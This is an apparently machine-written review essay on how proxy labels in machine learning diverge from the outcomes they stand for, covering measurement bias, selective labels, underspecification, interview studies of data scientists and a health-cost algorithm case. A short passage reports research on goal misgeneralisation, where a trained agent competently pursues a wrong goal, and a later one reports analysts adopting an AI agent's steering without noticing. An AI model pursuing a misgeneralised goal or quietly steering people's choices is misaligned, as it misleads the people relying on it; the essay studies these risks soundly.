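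In causal Goodhart, the decision-maker's own action breaks the link between measure and goal. Someone who uses a model of wind speed to place windmills changes the wind by building them. If the city fixed rattling manhole covers to reduce complaints, complaints would fall without any drop in injuries.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. Residents who learn that ten complaints bring a crew can file ten each. The standard story, which may not be true, is that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect the reward.

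### Error that differs between groups

All of this can happen even when the error favours no district, but reporting rates often favour one district over another. Suppose residents report 50 per cent of road hazards in one district and 20 per cent in another. If the city sends a crew after ten complaints, the first district gets one when it has about 20 hazards, and the second when it has about 50. In general, a threshold of $T$ complaints in a district with reporting rate $r$ corresponds to $T/r$ hazards.

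If both districts have 40 hazards, the first produces 20 complaints and the second produces 8. A model that predicts 20 and 8 complaints is perfectly accurate, and the second district gets no crew. The ranking of streets within each district may still be sound if the reporting rate is the same throughout that district. The distortion appears when the city compares streets in different districts, as it does whenever it uses a single citywide list.

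The city could divide each count by the reporting rate, but it cannot work out that rate from complaints alone. Eight complaints could mean 40 hazards at a rate of 20 per cent or 16 hazards at a rate of 50 per cent. If the city assumes a rate of 25 per cent for the second district, it estimates 32 hazards instead of 40.

Police records have the same problem. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, cite research from Seattle in which concentrating police in some areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. They also cite a study in which the rate of speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after researchers accounted for actual speeding, estimated from mobile phone movements.

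### Decisions that affect the label

A reporting rate concerns the link between an event and its record. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) places that link in a larger causal diagram for models that help people make decisions. It uses "target variable bias" for any systematic difference between the outcome people care about and the label a model predicts.

A school might use a model to decide which pupils get tutoring in mathematics. In the diagram, $Y^*$ represents whether a pupil lacks a grasp of the subject, which is the outcome that matters, and $Y$ represents the proxy, whether the pupil fails the final exam. $X$ represents facts the model can use, such as past grades, and $Z$ represents things only the teachers know, such as trouble at home. $D$ is the decision to tutor. Arrows run from $X$ and $Z$ to $D$, and from $D$ to both $Y^*$ and $Y$. Lines also connect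 $X$ and $Z$ to the outcomes, and their direction depends on the domain. In medicine, for example, a disease (the outcome) may cause a test result (part of $X$).

Outcome measurement error concerns the link between $Y^*$ and $Y$. A pupil who understands the mathematics may fail because the exam is in her second language, so a model that correctly predicts her failure still misidentifies what she needs.

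Intervention effects, or treatment effects, come from the arrows that lead from $D$ to the outcomes. Suppose 100 pupils with low grades would all fail without tutoring, the school tutors them, and 70 pass. A model trained on the school's records predicts a 30 per cent risk of failure for such pupils. If the school regards 30 per cent as low and stops tutoring such pupils, they will all fail. The model most underestimates the risk without tutoring for the pupils who benefit most from it.

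The same arrows can leave rows with no label, a problem known as selective labels. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it lends the money. If it lends to 600 of 1,000 applicants, it has no repayment record for the other 400. The same problem arises with bail, because only defendants whom a judge releases can be rearrested before trial.

If the bank had chosen its 600 borrowers at random, the missing 400 would do little harm. Selection bias arises because $X$ and $Z$ affect $D$. If the bank accepted 95 per cent of salaried applicants and 10 per cent of self-employed ones, its model would be trained on the repayment outcomes of very few self-employed people and would probably be less accurate for them.

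Confounding occurs when something in $Z$ has arrows to both the decision and the outcome. For example, suppose half of a group of pupils with identical grades have trouble at home that only their teachers know about. Without tutoring, 60 per cent of these pupils and 20 per cent of the others would fail. Tutoring lowers the 60 per cent to 40, and teachers give it only to the pupils with trouble at home. The records then show a failure rate of 40 per cent with tutoring and 20 per cent without. Tutoring appears to double the risk of failure, although it cuts their risk by a third. The school cannot detect this mistake from its data, which do not record trouble at home.

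Four of these five biases disappear if the decision cannot affect the outcome. For example, estimating the calories in a photographed meal does not change the meal, so measurement error is the only bias left. Guerdan and colleagues note that laboratory studies of people working with AI often use such tasks, whereas real deployments usually involve decisions meant to change the outcome.

They recommend that teams set out their measurement model separately from the prediction model, which can be tested on held-out data. For the measurement model, one of their suggestions is a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, in which a team imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what could still go wrong. Even if a school could predict perfectly which pupils will fail the exam under its present policy, it could not tell from those predictions which tutored pupils could do without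 tutoring. The diagram helps a team find such problems but does not estimate their size, which takes further data or explicit assumptions.

### How an informative feature can make predictions worse

When a model performs poorly, teams often give it more facts about each case. If the label differs from the truth only by independent noise, this generally improves predictions of both the label and the truth. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that when the label is biased, adding facts can make predictions of the truth worse.

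Under their condition, a team should leave out a new feature if, among cases that are alike on all the other features, it correlates with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. The proof assumes the model's prediction is linear in the new feature.

Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood and the other in a lightly policed one. If the neighbourhood has no effect on how often people offend, the person from the heavily policed one has probably committed fewer offences, since it takes fewer there to build up the same record, and so is less likely to offend in future. But that person is more likely to be arrested again, because there are more police around. A model that predicts arrests from past arrests and neighbourhood therefore gives the higher score to the person who is less likely to offend.

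The equations in the appendix to Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' paper allow an exact calculation. Suppose every variable has a variance of 1, policing and offending each raise arrests with a coefficient of 0.4, and past and future offending correlate at 0.4. The best prediction of future arrests from past arrests $A_0$ is $0.22A_0$. Adding the level of policing $Z$ changes this to $0.08A_0 + 0.37Z$. The table gives the mean squared error of each prediction.

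| Model, trained on arrests | Error in predicting arrests | Error in predicting offending |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess for everyone | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |

The third model is easily the best by the usual test, but it is worse at predicting offending than giving everyone the same score.

More generally, let $\hat{Y}$ be the prediction with the extra feature, $Y$ the true outcome and $X$ the other features. Adding the feature changes the squared error on the true outcome by

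$$E[\text{Var}(\hat{Y} \mid X)] - 2\,E[\text{Cov}(\hat{Y}, Y \mid X)].$$

The first term measures how much the new feature changes the predictions, and it is never negative. The feature helps only if the covariance is more than half the first term. A feature with a positive covariance can therefore still do harm if its relation to the truth is weak.

A team can check a feature's correlation with the proxy in its own data, but usually not its correlation with the outcome the proxy stands for. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with 25,918 felony arrests from one American county, for which they had to simulate future offending. The model worked better without location if they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than similar people elsewhere, and better with it if they assumed these people were sufficiently more likely to offend. In health-care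 data that did include a measure of need, a model trained to predict costs identified more high-need patients at every programme size when they removed past costs and demographic facts from its inputs.

### Gaps that remain with a perfect label

Even if the label is exactly what the team wants, the training data may not determine which model the team gets. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source. If those models behave differently on other data, arbitrary details such as the random starting values can determine how the system behaves in use.

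Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, and this rate is all that can be estimated from the case counts. A transmission rate of 0.5 with 4 infectious days gives growth of 0.25 a day, as does a transmission rate of 0.3 with 20 infectious days. Both fit the early counts perfectly, but about 15 per cent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 53 per cent in the second. D'Amour and colleagues show a pair of fits whose peaks differ by orders of magnitude.

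"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports that models with similar test scores can differ in how well they work on another population, using real genetic data. Many genetic variants occur together, so a model can use any one of a group with almost the same result. The paper compares 1,000 models that predicted pressure inside the eye and differed only in which variants they used. All did about equally well on British participants in UK Biobank, a large health database, but their results on "non-British" participants varied much more. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, so choosing the best model on the British test set was little help in finding one that worked for the others.

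Relying on the spray paint around potholes is a different fault, which D'Amour and colleagues call structural. It improves the test score, so any well-trained model will tend to do it. They cite a real skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, a sound model would score just as well as a faulty one, but the training procedure doesn't favour it. As a remedy, they propose stress tests, which evaluate models on cases chosen to tell these models apart, such as patients from another population.

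Goal misgeneralisation is a related failure in systems that learn to act. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes it from a loss of ability, because the system still acts competently in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. For example, a repair robot might earn one point for each pothole it fills. If every pothole in training has an orange cone beside it, a robot that heads for cones earns as many points as one that looks for holes. On a street with cones around a parked van, the robot that heads for cones drives up smoothly and pours asphalt next to the van. The reward was correct throughout, and better driving would not prevent the mistake. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that improving such a system's abilities can make it pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

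A few training examples in which the proxy and the goal differ may not prevent this. If cones and potholes are apart on 2 per cent of training streets, the cone-following robot still gets 98 per cent of the reward, and training that stops slightly short of the optimum may produce that robot. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that this can happen when training approximately maximises the average reward. It cannot happen under an objective that minimises the largest expected shortfall in any setting, because the cone-follower gets no reward on the 2 per cent of streets where cones and potholes are apart. In small grid worlds, existing methods based on this idea were more robust than ordinary training, though they did not always find the policy that minimises the largest shortfall.

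### What more data can cure

More data of the same kind reduces random error. If the city averages each block's score over nine months, and the errors in different months are independent, the error variance falls to a ninth of its one-month value. The expected true value for a block with a score of 3 is then 2.7 instead of 1.5. Gao and colleagues likewise found that training reward models on more comparisons led to better true scores.

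Collecting more data does not average out an error that repeats. If hazards and complaints both rise tenfold, residents still report 50 per cent of hazards in one district and 20 per cent in the other. Another decade of loans under the same rules would still include no repayments from the people the bank refused. In the arrest example, 1.14 is the error with unlimited data, so more rows would only bring a real model's error closer to that figure.

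Correcting these faults requires a different kind of data. Random inspections would reveal the reporting rates. The bank could lend to a few randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally refuse, though some would default. For the epidemic, following a few dozen patients to see how long they stay infectious would distinguish between the two forecasts, while more case counts from the first weeks would only help estimate the growth rate more precisely. The robot's training data would have to include streets where cones and potholes appear separately, and enough of them to affect what it learns. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that more varied training can reduce the problem.

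Data collected before a system's launch cannot show how people will respond to it. Residents have no reason to file ten complaints each until doing so brings a crew, so to detect this the city would have to keep inspecting randomly chosen streets for as long as it uses the list.

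## Interviews and workplace studies: how teams choose what to predict

The arguments so far concern the consequences of a target variable that has already been chosen. But a working team can still be changing its target months into a project, often because nobody has data on the outcome the team first wanted to predict.

### How "lead quality" became a credit score

Passi and Barocas give the most detailed account of such a change. From June to November 2017, one of them worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company, which they call DataVector, and conducted more than 50 interviews there. The project they describe took place at a subsidiary, "CarCorp", which collects the details of people who want a car loan but have bad credit or little credit history. It sells these details, known as leads, to car dealers. The project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads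 so that dealers would keep buying them.

Staff disagreed about what lead quality meant. Some thought it depended on the applicant's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business, so they settled on "financeability", whether the dealer could finance the purchase. Because dealers have different approval rules, a person one dealer turns away may get a loan from another. The task became matching each lead with the dealer most likely to approve it.

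This required records of dealers' past decisions. CarCorp had processed nearly two million leads in 2017, but few dealers told it whom they had approved, and they had little to gain from doing so. The data scientists advised the company to start collecting this information. Meanwhile, both teams looked for a substitute in the data they already had.

CarCorp had credit scores for about 10 per cent of its leads. The scores improved its predictions of who could get a loan, so the business analysts asked whether a model could predict the score for the other 90 per cent, and the score went from being an input to being the target variable.

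The credit scores came as ranges because American law bars CarCorp from getting a person's exact score from a credit bureau without consent. The firms that supplied the ranges also divided them differently. For example, one might use 476–525, and another 451–500 and 501–550. According to market research and trade wisdom, people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the analysts proposed that the model only separate scores above 500 from those below. But the 476–525 range included scores on both sides of that line, and a great many leads were in it. CarCorp therefore had no usable label for many of the people closest to the cut-off, where mistakes mattered most.

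At best, the models did slightly better than a coin flip. Free tax statistics by postcode did not help. The team considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, but could not find out whether they would help without paying for them. Two months later the company halted the project for lack of progress.

By then the credit score stood for a dealer's decision, the decision for financeability, and financeability for quality. Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. Even when each link in such a chain is strong, its two ends may be only weakly correlated. If each of three links has a correlation of $r$ (at least 0.5), the lowest possible correlation between the ends is $4r^3 - 3r$, which is about 0.22 when $r$ is 0.9.

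Each change was a sensible response to an obstacle, but the staff lost sight of the earlier goals. When they could not predict credit scores, the data scientist blamed the data, while the business analyst blamed the problem itself, because people have bad credit for thousands of reasons that no database records. Even with perfect predictions, CarCorp would not have known which dealer had the right car, or which dealers lent to people with scores below 500.

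The change also affected who might get a loan. Matching gives most applicants some chance, since each lead goes to the dealer most likely to approve it. With a cut-off at 500, CarCorp might never pass on people with lower scores, even to dealers who had lent to such people before. But a matching model trained on dealers' past decisions would repeat their prejudices. Passi and Barocas do not think either version is obviously fairer. The staff never explicitly debated fairness, and cost and available data influenced their choice far more. Passi and Barocas chose this project because its problem changed so visibly. It may therefore be an extreme case, although they report similar dynamics in other projects at the company.

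### Five criteria for a target variable

Guerdan and colleagues looked for more general patterns in *Measurement as Bricolage*, for which they interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare. In late 2023, each spent about an hour describing a past project and then working on an invented one. The invented task was to predict which patients would have high "medical acuity", or which students were "academically at risk", from a list of available outcomes. After participants gave a first opinion, the interviewer showed them how well models predicted each outcome and asked them to reconsider.

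The title takes the word "bricolage" from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, who used it for making things out of whatever is at hand. The participants seldom had data collected for their purpose. They wanted a target that captured the construct (validity), but weighed this against four other criteria.

| Criterion | Question | Example of a compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive performance | Can a model predict this outcome well enough? | A researcher replaced heart disease with kidney function, which was easier to predict. |
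| Simplicity | Can colleagues understand and maintain it? | An analyst gave up a model that combined several signs of student engagement, because engineers and product managers distrusted it. |
| Portability | Will other sites have the same data? | A veterinary team used coarse health records so that its model could run in other clinics. |
| Resources | What would better data cost? | A tutoring company did without extra tests, which would have taken up pupils' school time. |

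### Five ways to change the target

When a target failed on one of these criteria, the participants changed it. Guerdan and colleagues group the changes into five strategies.

Piggybacking means reusing a formulation from an earlier project. One participant built a tool that graded essays from one to six and chose the most prominent metric in the literature, quadratic weighted kappa. It measures agreement with human graders and penalises large disagreements most. The resulting model almost never gave a six. If few essays deserve the top grade, a model can agree well with graders overall without ever giving it. But some students submitted the same essay 30 to 60 times in pursuit of a perfect score, so the team changed the metric.

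In composing, a data scientist builds one target out of several outcomes. A participant who wanted to measure the "academic work ethic" of new college students predicted their school grades from their test scores, then subtracted the predicted grades from the actual ones. A student with a predicted average of 3.4 and an actual average of 2.9 would score −0.5, which counted as a sign of poor work ethic. While teaching, the participant later noticed that students with low scores on this measure were more willing to copy homework. They were also less likely to stay in college and graduate, which is some evidence of predictive validity. However, illness or an evening job could also lower a student's grades relative to test scores and make it harder to graduate.

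The CarCorp team used swapping when it replaced dealers' decisions with credit scores. In the diabetes project in the table, the researcher wanted to predict "health complications" and started with heart disease, which proved hard to predict. Kidney function was easier because the available blood measurements were closely related to it. However, these inputs partly overlapped with the definition of the outcome, so a good score might have meant little. The researcher accepted this because the aim was to demonstrate a new method, but would have worried more about a model for use in a clinic.

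Bridging uses an easily collected measure for everyone and checks it against a harder-to-collect one where that exists. The tutoring company wanted to know whether rewriting its mathematics lessons had helped weak readers, but it had reading scores from only a small fraction of schools. The team trained a model to estimate reading ability from how pupils worked through an early lesson, and compared the estimates with the scores it had. Bridging is the best safeguarded of the five strategies because the team could test its proxy against a second measurement. The team still had to assume that pupils' work in the lesson was related to reading ability in the same way in schools without reading scores.

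When a team refines an outcome, it keeps the outcome but adjusts its definition. Veterinary medicine had no classification of diseases as mature as the one for people, so a data scientist and a vet wrote rules for deciding from a pet's records whether it had a disease such as diabetes. They looked for animals that the rules misclassified, changed the rules, and repeated this 20 to 30 times. The data scientist was content to stop with about 10 per cent of diseases mislabelled.

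### Fixed cut-offs for accuracy, flexible standards for validity

Several participants had a fixed minimum for predictive performance. One would not go ahead with a project unless the model's AUROC reached 0.7. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and ranking every positive case above every negative one gives 1.

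No participant had a minimum standard for validity comparable to the one for predictive performance. Participants accepted less validity when the stakes seemed low or when they could compensate elsewhere, such as in the user interface. The tutoring company's data scientist said a looser standard was acceptable because the analysis was not "high stakes", unlike university admissions. Guerdan and colleagues think the two are treated differently because predictive performance can be expressed as one number, whereas validity requires several kinds of evidence.

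Teams that set a fixed cut-off for predictive performance but a flexible standard for validity will tend to favour outcomes that are easy to predict. Suppose a model reaches an AUROC of 0.66 for heart disease and 0.85 for kidney function. A team with a cut-off of 0.7 would choose kidney function, even if heart disease better represented the complications that patients suffer. Guerdan and colleagues use the term "standard erosion" for people lowering their standard of validity from one reformulation to the next, and they found signs of it in several projects.

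The participants thought about validity, though few used the word. One pointed out that a patient may spend twelve hours in an emergency department because it is short of staff. Another printed out student essays and asked former teachers to explain the grades. These examples are evidence against Mussgnug's description of researchers who predict a convenient index and leave others to interpret it. However, the participants had graduate training or work experience in their fields and may have been more careful than most.

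One of them abandoned a project over validity alone. The model was supposed to flag patients in a general clinic who might have coeliac disease, and it predicted test results with good accuracy. But doctors had ordered the test only for patients who already looked sick to them, so the model had learned to tell sick-looking patients with the disease from sick-looking patients without it. The clinic wanted to use it on everyone, including people whom no doctor would have thought to test. The accuracy figure could not show this problem, because the test set also came from patients whom doctors had chosen to test. The team found no solution and stopped, despite strong support for the project. The data scientist later came across case-control methods, a family of biostatistics techniques that Guerdan and colleagues consider tailor-made for the problem.

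One case in fifteen is too little evidence to estimate how often projects end this way. Even in a random sample, it would be compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 32 per cent, and Guerdan and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks. They also asked people to recall their own work, so they probably heard more about flaws that someone had noticed than about unnoticed ones. Still, a single well-described case is enough to show that good accuracy doesn't guarantee a sound target.

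### Planning the measure or making do

Some teams create their own labels, which gives them more freedom to plan. Muller and colleagues, whose study Guerdan and colleagues summarise, also interviewed fifteen data scientists and found three approaches to defining labels. Principled teams wrote the annotation guidelines before labelling began, iterative teams revised them as labelling went on, and improvisational teams treated the whole process as open-ended. Revising the guidelines can improve a definition, as it did for the pet diseases, but earlier labels still follow the old rules unless someone updates them.

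Researchers disagree about how much a team should plan in advance. In the tradition behind measurement theory, the analyst defines the construct, designs a measure and only then collects data. Hofman and colleagues have proposed a strict version for predictive modelling, in which data scientists would register their problem formulation before training a model. Guerdan and colleagues compare this to "blindfolding the bricoleur". People often cannot tell what their data can support until they work with the data. The tutoring company's data scientist said that with unlimited data the team would have tested everyone. Some data scientists whom Hofman and colleagues interviewed also feared that registration would stop them from adjusting to problems they discovered later.

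Guerdan and colleagues support their case with examples from other fields. Rigid urban renewal schemes often destroyed neighbourhoods that worked, and software companies moved from detailed advance plans to short cycles of building and revising. The comparison with software is weak because a programmer usually learns of a mistake when the program crashes or a user complains, while a data scientist who chooses the wrong target may still get an excellent test score. Working with the data reveals some faults, such as a heart outcome that no model can predict. But the coeliac problem came to light because someone asked which patients doctors send for testing, a question the team could have asked before training anything.

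Planning could not have given CarCorp data on the dealers' decisions, but it might have helped the company notice that it was no longer working on lead quality. Someone would have had to write down at the start what quality meant and compare each new target with that definition. A team can improvise about which column to use while keeping its definition of the construct fixed, or at least announcing when it changes.

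Guerdan and colleagues propose a similar compromise. A team would set a minimum standard for each of the five criteria before it begins, improvise as much as it likes, and drop the project if no version meets them all. This would make standard erosion visible. But a minimum for validity usually requires something to compare the proxy with, such as the reading scores, and many teams have no such data. No study here had two teams work on the same problem, one with a plan and one without, so it remains unknown which approach leads to better targets.

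### Metrics for language-model products

Teams that build products on language models make a similar choice when they decide how to judge the output. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed nineteen people who work on such products, including a healthcare transcription system, an educational platform and a legal research tool. Most did not train models, so they chose metrics rather than target variables.

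Twelve participants began with what they called "vibe checks", in which they tried the system and noticed what felt wrong. Fourteen described narrowing broad terms, for example from "useful" to "saves money or improves quality", or from "engaging" to storyline and interaction. One participant kept a list of things he had liked or disliked in past outputs and used it as criteria. This is close to systematisation, except that the definition depends on which outputs the person has seen.

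Office politics also influenced the choice. At one company, a participant called a meeting because designers, product managers and engineers were discussing different things. They settled on "groundedness", whether an answer has support in the customer's documents, because it was the option people "were rejecting the least". Colleagues had dismissed relevance as too hard to measure. A grounded answer can still be irrelevant, for example if a chatbot accurately quotes the parking rules in reply to a question about parental leave. Another team wanted a single number that people could follow without knowing how it is calculated, so it reported an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the system finds.

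Seventeen of the nineteen participants had trouble acting on their results. When the participant with the groundedness metric asked what the company would do about a score of 0.5, the best answer she got was that it would "monitor for trends". A low score could come from the prompt, the document search or the model, and the score doesn't show which. Even a valid metric may therefore not help a team improve its product.

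Van der Maden and colleagues regard vibe checks as a necessary adaptation to unpredictable systems, and think researchers should support the checks rather than replace them. Their interviews show that people rely on vibe checks, but not that the checks find the important faults. One of their own examples gives reason for doubt, since a team saw nothing wrong with its chatbot until a young Black woman told them it was patronising.

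Larger surveys suggest that informal choices are common. A study at Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues drew 332 survey responses, and 46.5 per cent reported choosing metrics ad hoc, according to van der Maden and colleagues. Before the current generation of models, Zhou and colleagues surveyed 61 people, mostly academics, who worked on text generation, and 54 per cent believed in using as many metrics as possible. Neither group represents the industry as a whole.

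### AI assistants that choose the target

Software offers little help with choosing a target. Guerdan and colleagues knew of only two systems designed for this. One, by Gala and colleagues, simulates how different target definitions affect fairness. Data scientists can now also leave the choice to a language model, intentionally or not.

Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code that predicts risk in child welfare, healthcare and job training. In all three settings, past decisions had affected the recorded outcomes, as tutoring affected exam results in the school example. A child-welfare hotline worker needs to know how likely a child is to be reported again if the agency does not investigate. Records of investigated children may understate this risk, because some of those families received help. One remedy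 is to train only on records of children the agency did not investigate. This works if the records include everything that influenced both the decision to investigate and the outcome, and if the agency left some children of every type uninvestigated.

Without guidance, the six models tested in August 2026 never used this remedy or an equivalent one in child welfare or healthcare, while five newer models used one in 23 per cent of their child-welfare answers and 2 per cent of their healthcare answers. In job training, the older models used one in 20 per cent of answers and the newer models in 78 per cent, perhaps because that dataset is well known in research on this problem. When the prompt explained in ordinary language how the intervention affects outcomes and how people would use the predictions, the newer models wrote suitable code in 1,345 of 1,350 answers.

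In 57 per cent of the newer models' unguided child-welfare answers, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not address it. Most of these answers warned that the code did not estimate risk without intervention. The prompt had asked for a prediction of re-referral, so the models arguably followed the instruction and flagged the difficulty. The healthcare result may also matter less than it seems, because only about 0.9 per cent of the patients were in the care programme and leaving them out would probably change the predictions little. Zhang and Coston also fixed the outcome column in advance and did not test whether a model would object to healthcare cost as a proxy for need, a question closer to the choice that CarCorp faced.

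An assistant's choice would matter less if analysts routinely overruled it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report a randomised trial in which 50 practitioners of causal inference used an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. One decision, according to Turner (2026) in *AI advice and expert judgment*, was whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. For each of four such decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, without the participants' knowledge.

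Participants followed the agent's preference 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. For the outcome measure alone, Zhang and Coston report 92 per cent. Afterwards, more than half the participants rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent when they justified their choices.

Both options in the trial were defensible, which is the more common situation when choosing a target, so the trial does not show that analysts would accept a bad one. Fifteen data scientists who improvise separately will make different choices, which their colleagues can compare. If they all consult the same assistant, they may choose the same proxy, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that the proxy is good.

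## Deployed systems: three cases in which the proxy and the goal differed

A whole industry can settle on one proxy. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools for predicting patients' health risks in the United States, judging their accuracy by how well they predicted costs. The industry estimates that such tools cover about 200 million people there each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the ten in live use.

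### Health-care costs in place of health need

Hospitals use the tool to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals want to offer them to the patients who would benefit most, and they assume that these are the patients with the greatest need for care. As a proxy for need, the tool predicts what each patient will cost in the coming year. It bases this prediction on the previous year's insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

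Obermeyer and colleagues had a commercial tool's inputs, training objective and scores, which outsiders seldom see together. They also had medical records for the same people, 43,539 white and 6,079 Black primary-care patients between 2013 and 2015. Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse kidney function, more severe anaemia and higher long-term blood sugar. Earlier research associates a blood sugar difference of that size with a 30 per cent difference in death rates.

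Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how this affected programme places. They swapped a white patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it if the Black patient was sicker, and repeated this until the patients on either side were equally ill. Black patients' share of the group above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. These figures are shares of the people the tool selects, although the paper's abstract could be read as giving shares of all Black patients.

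A hospital that checked the tool's accuracy would have found nothing wrong. Write $R$ for the risk score, $C$ for a patient's actual costs and $H$ for the number of chronic illnesses. The study found that

$$E[C \mid R, \text{Black}] \approx E[C \mid R, \text{white}], \qquad E[H \mid R, \text{Black}] > E[H \mid R, \text{white}].$$

At the median score, Black patients went on to cost \$5,147 and white patients \$4,995. In the top 5 per cent, the figures were \$35,541 and \$34,059. Costs were therefore similar for patients with similar scores, but Black patients cost \$1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of illnesses. Suppose two people each have four illnesses, and next year's bill is \$10,000 for the white patient and \$8,200 for the Black patient. A model that predicts both bills to the dollar has a perfect accuracy score but still ranks the white patient higher.

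Average scores would not have revealed the problem either, and might even have made the tool seem to favour Black patients. Their average score was slightly higher than that of white patients (the 52nd percentile, against the 50th) and their costs were 12 per cent higher, but they had 58 per cent more chronic illnesses.

All these patients had insurance, so lack of cover does not explain the lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, and that discrimination and distrust of doctors also matter. They cite a randomised trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

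They then trained three new models on two-thirds of the data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients in the remaining third whom each model ranked highest. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
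|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the label from total costs to illnesses nearly doubles the share of Black patients in the group and hardly changes how much avoidable cost the group accounts for. Avoidable cost matters because these programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care. The 26.7 per cent is a more realistic guide to what a new label can achieve than the simulation's 46.5 per cent. The simulation used the illnesses that patients later had, which cannot be known in advance, and it only replaced white patients with Black ones.

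The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then trained a model on an index that combined health and cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Using fewer inputs can help even when a team has only cost labels. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained a cost model with fewer inputs on a synthetic version of this hospital's data, and it enrolled more Black patients and more high-need patients at every programme size. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* used the same choice between cost and illness labels to test AEquity, a method for finding biased labels in small samples.

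Doctors had the final say over most patients, but they seem to have done little to correct the scores. Among the people who entered the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Random enrolment among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and the paper's test (P = 0.83) suggests the difference could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have given 26.9 per cent.

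The study's count of chronic illnesses includes only those a clinician has recorded, so people who see doctors less often may be sicker than the count suggests. The clinical measurements reduce this concern, but they also require an appointment. The study assumed, but did not test, that the sickest patients gain most from the programme. It also did not follow any patients who would have entered the programme under a new label.

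### What has happened to cost-based tools since

The product was UnitedHealth Group's Impact Pro. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* reports that New York's financial and health regulators wrote to the company in October 2019, the month the study appeared. They told it to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. The company answered that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This is accurate, but it describes how well the tool predicts the proxy.

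Rules for American health plans have since moved away from using cost alone to measure risk. The National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), which accredits these plans, requires them to sort members by risk at least once a year. Under its guidance, as California's Department of Health Care Services summarises it in *NCQA Population Health Management Requirements*, methods that use only cost information do not meet the requirement. California has gone further for Medi-Cal, its public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, requires risk algorithms to reduce racial and other biases by considering "disease burden relative to utilization" and risk factors beyond cost and past use of care.

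The state has built its own tool to do this. According to DHCS's *About RSST*, Medi-Cal plans must use the tool's risk tiers from 1 January 2027 to decide whom to contact first. DHCS's *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2026) describes thirteen models, which the department trained on claims and enrolment records. For adults and children, they predict harmful health events, social risk, and underuse of care. The underuse models predict who is likely to miss needed care, such as a follow-up appointment after an emergency visit. A cost model would tend to give such a person a low score.

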